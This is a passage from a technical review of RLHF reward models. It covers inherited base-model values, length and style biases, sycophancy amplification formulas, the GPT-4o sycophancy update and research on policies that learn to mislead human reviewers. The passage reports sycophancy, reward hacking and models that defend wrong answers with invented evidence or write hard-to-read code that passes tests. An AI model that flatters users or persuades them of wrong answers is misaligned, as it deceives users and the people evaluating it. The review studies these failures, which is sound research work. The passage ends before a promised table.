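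The training method may also explain some of the persistence in the controlled runs. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. It is unclear whether training every weight would overwrite more of the base model.

One-word answers are a small part of what a reward model has to score. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues also searched for longer high-scoring answers by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score. They found similar themes, but many of the highest-scoring strings were ungrammatical, and one ended in "imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Neither study trained a policy on the rewards it examined. If someone did, and built the policy and the reward model on the same base model, that model's biases would shape the optimal policy through both the base policy π₀ and the reward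 r. A larger β would protect against errors in the reward only by making the optimal policy depend more on π₀.

Reward models also seem to inherit a bias toward common words. The 2025 study found that common English words tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word is, the effect remained significant in two of the ten models for "the best thing ever", five for "the greatest" and eight for "the worst". A word's frequency has little to do with whether it is a good answer, but it is the sort of thing a network learns from predicting text.

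The human rankings used for comparison came from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 volunteers had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and ideas. The rank correlation between these rankings and a reward model's averaged 0.29, compared with 0.55 between two reward models. The volunteers' favourite, "Universe", ranked 320th on average among the models. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. The volunteers were not a representative sample and saw pictures with each item, so some disagreement was likely anyway.

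A more worrying discrepancy is that the volunteers ranked "Black people" about 200th out of some 7,500 items, while the models ranked it about 6,600th. Christian and colleagues suspect that this comes from the preference data, where references to minority groups may appear disproportionately in responses that raters rejected as harmful. A reward model can then learn to penalise the reference itself. The discrepancy probably comes less from the base model than from this correlation in the comparisons.

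### Why length comes first

The best-documented shortcut reward models learn is to prefer longer answers. Researchers noticed early on that RLHF made answers longer, but largely dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues traced it mainly to the reward models. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies on three datasets: web questions with human judgements, technical questions with upvotes, and dialogues with synthetic preferences. On the web questions, average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens.

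One study measured how much of the gain in reward came from length by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing the policy before and after training within each bin. Improvement at a given length accounted for only 2% of the gain on web questions, 27% on dialogues and 53% on technical questions. The share may be highest for technical questions because those answers were already close to the length limit.

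Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded answers for being close to a longer target length. The resulting policy beat the starting one in 56% of comparisons on web questions, 59% on technical questions and 64% on dialogues. Ordinary RLHF won 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges were language models, which may favor longer answers. But picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy won only 48% of the time on web questions, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the difference, since it discourages repetitive padding and so pushes the policy towards adding description.

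On web questions, raters had only a mild preference for length, choosing the longer answer 55.7% of the time, yet the correlation between length and learned reward was 0.72 among answers to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues followed each training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs, the gap between the two answers' scores stayed near zero, meaning that the reward model had learned little from them. Raters had preferred the longer answer in most of the pairs the model confidently got right, and the shorter answer in the overwhelming majority of those it confidently got wrong.

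Preference data favors longer answers because annotators are instructed to prefer informative ones, which tend to be longer, as Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. A reward model can therefore lower its loss on many pairs at once by learning that longer is better, and all of those pairs push its weights in the same direction. The other qualities that make an answer good vary by prompt, from a correct date to a working loop, so they push the weights in more varied directions. Christian and colleagues (2026) connect inherited values to the same tendency, citing several studies in which networks trained by gradient descent learned simple functions first.

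Learning a shortcut early, such as favoring long responses, also slows the reward model's learning of other features. The Bradley-Terry loss changes the weights in proportion to σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)), which is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and 0.27 once the chosen response is 1 point ahead. The reward model therefore learns less about accuracy from a pair in which the accurate response already scores higher because it is longer. Pairs in which the shorter response was preferred produce larger updates than before, but there are fewer of them, and as long as length and quality go together, the data may not separate the two at all.

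Some of the correlation between length and score is justified. Lamparth and colleagues review evidence that scores rise with length when the extra tokens carry information, and that in an uncorrected reward model the relation flattens beyond about 100 tokens.

### Style, and how a slight preference becomes a strong one

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. A language model rewrote answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible, then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so that both versions in a pair would show the effects of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the scores of four reward models and the choices of three chatbots acting as judges.

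Overall, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They did best on list formatting, which people also like, with roughly 15% disagreement. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model, so the reward model favored features that people, on balance, slightly disliked.

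All four reward models had trained on the Skywork dataset, and the researchers examined 2,500 of its response pairs. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

Part of the amplification follows from how scores work. Under the Bradley-Terry model, winning 54.4% of the time corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.18. If a reward model has learned exactly that gap for jargon, then whenever two responses differ only in jargon, it will score the one with jargon higher. The optimal policy at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of using jargon by about six. For list formatting, with a gap of 0.64, it would multiply the odds by about 600. A mild preference among raters can thus become near-universal behavior in a policy, even if the reward model has learned the strength of that preference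 correctly.

Some newer reward models are biased against long answers rather than towards them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top-ranked one on RewardBench 2, on school maths problems. The models had to choose between a wrong answer of about 180 words and a correct one, which was either about 170 words long or padded to nearly 480. An older model, built on DeBERTa, performed at chance when the correct answer was short but usually chose it when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards length, were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was long, and sometimes preferred the shorter wrong one.

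They also found that rewards depended weakly on which language model's style a response resembled. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more probable a response was under that model than under the others, and tested whether this correlated with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with particular language models. Preference datasets contain a lot of text from a few model families, so a reward model may learn to reward a familiar style as if it were quality.

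### Confidence and agreement

A rater who cannot check an answer may take a confident tone as a sign that the answer is right. Fein and colleagues tested how tone affects reward models' scores by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers on four question sets. An ideal reward model would score a correct answer higher when it is direct and a wrong answer higher when it is hedged. All five reward models they tested scored wrong answers higher when they were direct. When the correct answer was the hedged one, accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. Lamparth and colleagues cite a related finding that reward models give the same response a higher score when it ends with a higher stated confidence.

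The evidence on flattery is less uniform. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models did so at a similar rate. The chatbots acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Despite the similar overall rates, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on about 40% of the individual pairs.

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favor a user's answer even when it is wrong. They took questions for which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Agreement is hard to separate from quality because users are often right. When the user suggested the correct answer, the best models agreed more than 95% of the time, and the researchers could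 not find a simple correction that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily stop a reward model from learning unintended preferences. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences from Gemma, which judged responses using Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight.

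### Two ways to get a reward from the same network

How engineers read a score out of the network also affects what it learns. Standard RLHF uses an explicit reward model, with an added linear layer that computes the score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains an implicit one, which uses the network's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

An explicit reward model and the implicit one learned through direct preference optimization (DPO) can start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same loss. Even so, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reported that the implicit model was consistently worse at ranking new responses.

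Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them. This counts against one explanation for the poor performance of these models, which was that they had to learn both because raising a response's reward means raising the probability of writing it. To score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one, the network never needs to raise the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the network starts with one chance in a trillion trillion of writing a correct answer, it can reach this margin and still almost never write one.

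One experiment tested whether difficulty in generating answers explains the gap between implicit and explicit reward models. It used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is, as far as anyone knows, hard in general. The implicit reward model told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new examples, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. It did this without being able to generate a single valid route in the experiment, so difficulty in generating answers cannot explain the gap.

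Razin and colleagues argue that implicit reward models depend too much on the exact words. When an explicit reward model trains on a pair, the score of some other response changes roughly in proportion to

h(other) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)),

where h is the internal state at the end of a response. A response that means much the same as the chosen one tends to have a similar state, so its score rises as well. In an implicit reward model, the chosen response gains probability token by token, and the probabilities at each position must add up to one. If "Yes" becomes more likely as the first word, "Certainly" may become less likely, although it means the same thing.

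To isolate this effect, the researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models on prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement. Four responses expressing agreement were always chosen, and four expressing disagreement were always rejected. Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so training had pushed the implicit models' rankings of the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

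The results were less extreme with realistic data. The table gives average accuracy for reward models built on six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
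| Maths | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models do better than implicit ones on new wording, as the theory predicts, but not on new subjects. The implicit models trained on chat did clearly better on maths and code. Dependence on wording does not explain that result, and Razin and colleagues expect that other factors are involved. Their theory also assumes that the models' internal states stay fixed during training, but these states changed in the experiments.

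### Pretraining supplies concepts as well as values

The paraphrase test is good evidence for the optimistic view of pretraining. Eight responses were enough to teach an explicit reward model to distinguish agreement from disagreement in words it had never trained on, because the network already represented that difference. If it also represents accuracy or honesty, a modest number of comparisons might make the reward depend on those qualities. That would weaken premise 2 of the general argument, that training does not single out the intended goal.

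A comparison in the study by Fein and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Three of their reward models shared a training pipeline but had different base models. The one built on Qwen3 0.6B preferred the user's wrong answer 43% of the time, compared with 24% for Qwen3 8B and 31% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Similar training evidently produced less of this error on a larger base model. The test used only questions that each model could already answer, so greater knowledge alone does not explain the larger models' advantage.

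But the mechanism that carries a concept over to new words also carries over biases. An explicit reward model computes its score from an internal state shaped by pretraining, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not distinguish the useful parts of that state from the accidental ones. A reward model can also represent a concept without its reward depending on it. For example, the reward models that sided with a mistaken user had picked the right answer when nobody suggested a wrong one.

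Whether a reward model keeps a leaning inherited from its base model seems to depend on how much information the preference comparisons contain about it. The preference for freedom or love faded with enough data in some models and persisted in others. This preference is harmless, and no experiment covered here found a dangerous one that came from the base model. It matters because no developer chose it and because reward models with high benchmark scores had it. Christian and colleagues found it by checking two dimensions of value that psychologists had already catalogued, and they warn that removing many such leanings at once may take more data than removing one.

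## How rater bias becomes sycophancy

The reward models that sided with a mistaken user may have learned this from their raters. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes or hopes to hear when accuracy or good judgement calls for disagreement. It is the best-understood unintended objective in RLHF, because researchers have studied each step from the raters' choices to the learned reward and the policy.

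### How much raters like agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human feedback contributes to sycophancy, using 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 described each pair of responses in terms of 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and a statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, although raters also favoured truthful responses. The effects were modest, and no single feature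 changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

The reward model behind Claude 2 had a similar weakness. When Sharma and colleagues gave it prompts in which users stated misconceptions, it scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because each sycophantic answer was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts, as judged by another reward model. Crowd workers also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, although they were not the users who held them.

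Optimising against this reward model made responses repeat a user's mistakes less often under best-of-N sampling but more often during reinforcement learning. The policy was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed too.

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid before measuring how far the responses agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

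| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the raters' preference for agreement is thus a preference for agreeing with users who are right. A reward model trained on their choices may still learn to reward agreement in general, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these datasets, so their figures describe only what the raters chose.

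### How optimisation amplifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how a given reward changes the rate of any behaviour. Let g(x, y) be 1 if a response agrees with a false claim in the prompt and 0 if it corrects the claim. The optimal policy multiplies the base policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β)/Z, so the rate of agreement becomes the base policy's average of g · exp(r/β), divided by Z. Z is itself the base policy's average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the original rate gives

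E_opt[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀(g, exp(r/β)) / Z,

where E₀ and Cov₀ are the average and covariance over the base policy's responses. (The paper writes β for what is 1/β here.) Agreement becomes more common exactly when the base policy's agreeing responses have, on average, larger values of exp(r/β) than its corrections.

When a response must either agree or correct, the formula becomes

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, with Z = p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀.

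Here p is the share of the base policy's responses that agree, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among agreeing and correcting responses.

Suppose every agreeing response scores 0.5 higher than every correction. A reward model learns this gap under the Bradley-Terry model if raters choose the agreeing response 62% of the time. The table shows how often the optimal policy agrees with the false claim.

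| Base policy agrees | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 64% | 99% |
| 1% of the time | 3% | 60% |

Shapira and colleagues write that a confident base policy "effectively eliminates" the amplification, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. The bottom row shows that this holds only for weak optimisation. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀ for any p, so strong optimisation can make a rare response common. In this example, the ratio grows from 2.7 at β = 0.5 to 148 at β = 0.1.

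Under weak optimisation, only the average rewards matter, so agreement rises if agreeing responses score higher on average. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest scores in each group, which can reverse the result. Suppose all agreeing responses score 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 3. If the base policy agrees 40% of the time, agreement rises to 60% at β = 1. Under the stronger optimisation of β = 0.25, it falls to about 2%, because almost all responses are now corrections that score 3. Similarly, a few very high-scoring sycophantic answers could reverse a trend towards correction.

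For best-of-N selection, the corresponding formula is

change in agreement = N · Cov₀(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than the response in question. The formula uses only the ranking of responses, so the size of the reward gap makes no difference. If every agreeing response outscores every correction, even by 0.001, a base policy that agrees 40% of the time will agree 87% of the time with N = 4. One that agrees 1% of the time will do so about 15% of the time with N = 16.

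Because both formulas depend on the base policy's responses, the same reward model can increase sycophancy in one policy and reduce it in another. This may partly explain the mixed results with Claude 2's reward model, since the best-of-N experiment and the reinforcement learning run started from different policies.

### When raters' choices make agreement pay

Whether the learned reward favours agreement depends on how raters compare an agreeing response with a correction. For each such pair, let P be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing response. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias, B, as the average of the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), over the pairs that the base policy would produce.

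If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and comparisons are unlimited, the learned reward gap between two responses equals the log-odds that raters prefer the first to the second. Agreeing responses therefore score B higher on average, and weak optimisation makes sycophancy more common on that prompt if and only if B is positive.

B can be negative even when raters choose agreement most of the time. Suppose raters prefer nine in ten agreeing responses to a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so obviously dangerous that they prefer it only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but B is about −0.09, because the strong preference against the dangerous responses outweighs the weak preference for the others. Even with B negative, agreement would still rise from 40% to about 97% at β = 0.1, because the policy can avoid the dangerous responses and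 produce the other nine kinds.

The condition is less reliable when no scoring function fits the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where B is about +0.32, yet the best-fitting reward scores agreement slightly lower. They also prove that agreement scores higher if B is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on these pairs.

In the main derivation, the reward model predicts every rater's choice as well as possible, and the policy maximises the stated objective exactly. The policy still becomes sycophantic because the raters' choices differ from the intended objective. A test on held-out comparisons from the same raters would not reveal the problem. If an answer-checking program produced the same tilt towards agreement, developers could treat it as a bug in the program, but here the tilt accurately reflects what people chose.

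Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement to truth. Raters may find a supportive answer kinder, even when they do not share the user's belief, or they may share the user's misconception. Shared misconceptions should matter most when people rate answers to their own prompts, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this kind of labelling produces more sycophantic models. Of the three datasets they compared, Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, had by far the largest preference for agreeing with invalid moral claims. That fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their raters, instructions and prompts.

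Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions could also bias raters, for instance by leading tired or distressed ones to favour emotionally validating answers. They have not yet tested this.

### Measuring the tilt and correcting it

Shapira and colleagues measured how often three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, favour agreement with the user. They took prompts from Sharma's test set in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the assistant's. For each prompt, they sampled 128 responses, half under an instruction to support the user and half under an instruction to put accuracy first, and scored them with the reward models.

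Each of the three reward models gave agreeing responses the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As the theory predicts, increasing N in best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on these prompts and less common on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from.

These shares are rough because the two instructions may have changed tone as well as agreement, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Agreement was also not always an error. For example, one prompt asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue.

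They also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop optimisation from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty from every response that agrees with a false claim:

λ = max(0, β · log(m₁ / m₀)).

In the worked example, λ is 0.5 at any β, which cancels the gap and returns agreement to 40%. The corrected policy has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF policy of any policy that agrees no more often than the base policy. It should therefore preserve most of what the model learned in training, but it leaves the base policy's sycophancy in place. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper suggests a single penalty that keeps average agreement at its original level.

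Even this version requires developers to know which prompts contain false claims and to detect agreement reliably. A policy could also learn to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the correction, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

An AI judge can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 1,000 steps on each rubric, and on a matching rubric that prioritised the opposite value.

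The models trained on the original rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of responses, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. This gap widened during training, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps. The researchers had chosen these values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy. When they tested 20 randomly chosen values, some increased it and others reduced it.

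### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this reward, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

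The covariance formula shows how this could happen. When a developer adds a second reward with weight w, the total reward is r₁ + w · r₂. Under weak optimisation, the change in agreement is then proportional to

Cov₀(g, r₁) + w · Cov₀(g, r₂).

If the main reward favours correcting users and their ratings favour agreeing with them, the weight w determines which response earns more reward overall. Ratings that are useful on the whole, as OpenAI says thumbs-down ratings often are, can still make agreement the higher-scoring response.

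However, the evidence that the ratings caused the sycophancy is circumstantial. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data. The company did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the ratings.

OpenAI's tests also failed to catch the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' reactions. Those reactions were unlikely to reveal the problem, because training had pushed the model too far towards responses that users like.

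OpenAI also noticed that users' saved memories sometimes made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured a related effect in 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The profiles and questions were synthetic, but the result shows that a model's sycophancy can change considerably without further training.

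### Wrong answers that persuade

Raters can also reward a wrong answer simply because it is convincing, even when the user has expressed no opinion. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes this more common in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and one on people's judgements of answers to such questions. For programs, they imitated hurried human reviewers by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

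People then had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the story, or ten minutes to judge each program. The last two columns show how often they accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

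Reviewers approved the outputs more often after training, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The model defended wrong answers about the stories with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs became harder to read but often passed every test the reviewers wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the outputs improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

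*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) re-examined the code and found that neither reward model received the story. The policy received only a short opening section, which in about 86% to 88% of cases contained too little information to answer the question. Because the policy could rarely determine the right answer and the reward model could not have identified it, training could improve almost nothing except how persuasive the writing was.

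Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but this time they supplied the full stories and used a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed most of the text again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full text therefore explains most of the improvement. But the reward hacking disappeared even when the text was missing, which conflicts with their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original hacking.

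Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They said that many developers shorten inputs in this way, and that they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentioned this and presented its training as standard practice. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment, where the shortened inputs affected only about a third of the problems. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

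The original experiment is still informative about graders that cannot check an answer. The policy had learned to get high scores from a reward model that did not have the story, and its wrong answers persuaded the human judges too, although they did have it. Lang and colleagues analysed a similar situation, in which raters see only part of what happened. Neither study measured how often commercial developers train models with graders that lack the information they need.

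## Which policies reinforcement learning favours

Several policies may earn the same reward in training but behave differently elsewhere, so what a model ends up pursuing depends partly on which high-scoring policies reinforcement learning tends to reach. Reinforcement learning acts only on differences among responses the policy already produces, so a learned reward that favours persuasion or agreement can change the policy only through those responses. Training often ends near the policy it started from, though researchers disagree about why.

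### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Policy-gradient methods compare responses to the same prompt. If every sampled response gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the reward gives the weights no reason to change. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher*, measure how much there is to compare by the reward variance,

V = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²],

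where y is a response from the policy and r̄(x) is the policy's average reward on prompt x. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

V^(−1/3),

with V averaged over the training prompts and measured before training starts. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result covers the true reward as well as the learned one. A small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove it, because the gradient might grow quickly, so they also show that low variance keeps the higher derivatives small.

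A reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, does not determine this variance. Suppose a policy nearly always writes one of two mediocre answers, which a reward model scores at 0.50 and 0.51, and almost never writes an excellent answer, which the model scores at 1. The ranking is perfect, but the policy learns very little from it. Another reward model might rank almost every pair wrongly but score one good answer far above all others. Razin and colleagues prove that training on such an inaccurate reward can raise the true reward in a time at most proportional to 1/π₀(y), where y is the good answer, while training on a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow.

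For the same reason, no reward model is best for every policy. A policy that sometimes writes answer A but hardly ever writes B learns quickly from a reward model that scores A well above other answers, and slowly from one that does this for B. The proofs assume exact gradients and a policy with a separate adjustable score for each response, so Razin and colleagues also ran experiments with ordinary language models.

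In one experiment, researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and used a strong reward model as the true reward. One learned reward model ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly, but its reward variance was 0.63. The researchers also shrank the gaps in the true reward without changing its ranking, which gave a perfectly accurate reward with a variance of 0.11. Training on this reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse.

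In a test of four public reward models on several policies, the best reward model varied with the policy. One had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training against it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise accordingly. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards, which cancels a uniform shrinking of the reward gaps between responses to a prompt, but this doesn't help when all the responses in a group score the same.

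This bias affects which parts of a learned reward influence the policy. If the policy always gets a question wrong, its answers don't differ in accuracy, so a reward that depends mostly on accuracy and slightly on length in effect rewards only length on that question.

The bias that keeps a policy from learning untried exploits can also keep it from learning useful abilities in RLVR. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when no attempt at a problem is correct, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce, even though these are the problems that most need new reasoning.

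### Staying close without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. Because learning rates and other settings affect how much a model forgets, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing more of the old abilities, most sharply in maths.

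To find out why, they built a task small enough to train a network on to completion. They first trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only on digits, counting any even label as correct for an even digit and any odd label as correct for an odd one. They measured forgetting by how much worse the network became at classifying the clothing.

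Many policies solve this task perfectly. Suppose the starting policy, shown a 4, answers "4" 50% of the time, "6" 10% of the time and "9" 40% of the time. Keeping only the rewarded answers in their original proportions gives "4" 83% of the time and "6" 17%. The KL divergence from the starting policy is log(1/0.6), or 0.51. Training on labels that call every even digit "6" produces an equally accurate policy, but its KL divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.3.

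Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all policies that are always right, the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀) keeps the rewarded answers in the same proportions as π₀. If the reward is 0 or 1, the closed-form solution for RLHF approaches this policy as β shrinks to zero. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy-gradient training converges to the nearest policy that is always right, provided that the set of possible policies is convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the set is also in it. Neural networks do not generally meet this condition.

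The proof treats training as alternating between exact reweighting and exact fitting, but ordinary gradient steps can behave differently. In the simplest case, where each response has its own adjustable score, that score rises at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄).

If the policy writes correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 20% of the time and wrong answers otherwise, A's score rises twice as fast as B's. A then becomes even more likely relative to B, although both earn the same reward. Policy gradient can therefore strengthen whichever rewarded behaviour was already more common, instead of preserving the original mixture.

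In the digit task, KL divergence from the starting policy, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. Changes in the weights or internal activations predicted it less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58. In the language models, KL divergence was a weaker predictor (R² = 0.71). The best predictor was KL(π₀ ‖ π), the reverse of the direction in the theorem, although the theorem's direction did almost as well in the digit task.

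Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which perfectly accurate labels would keep the network closest to its starting point. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels preserved more of the old ability than reinforcement learning did. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched that model's trade-off. In this task, the advantage of reinforcement learning came from the distribution it reached, which other methods could also reach.

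### Competing explanations for forgetting

Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it makes bad responses less likely. Lai and colleagues had suggested that reinforcement learning forgets less because it learns from these negative examples. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the science questions with four methods, which used either the policy's own samples or outside text, each with and without negative examples. The two methods that used the policy's own samples forgot less, and negative examples made little difference.

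Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. The losses are averages over tasks that the model did not train on, including two safety tests. A negative loss is an improvement.

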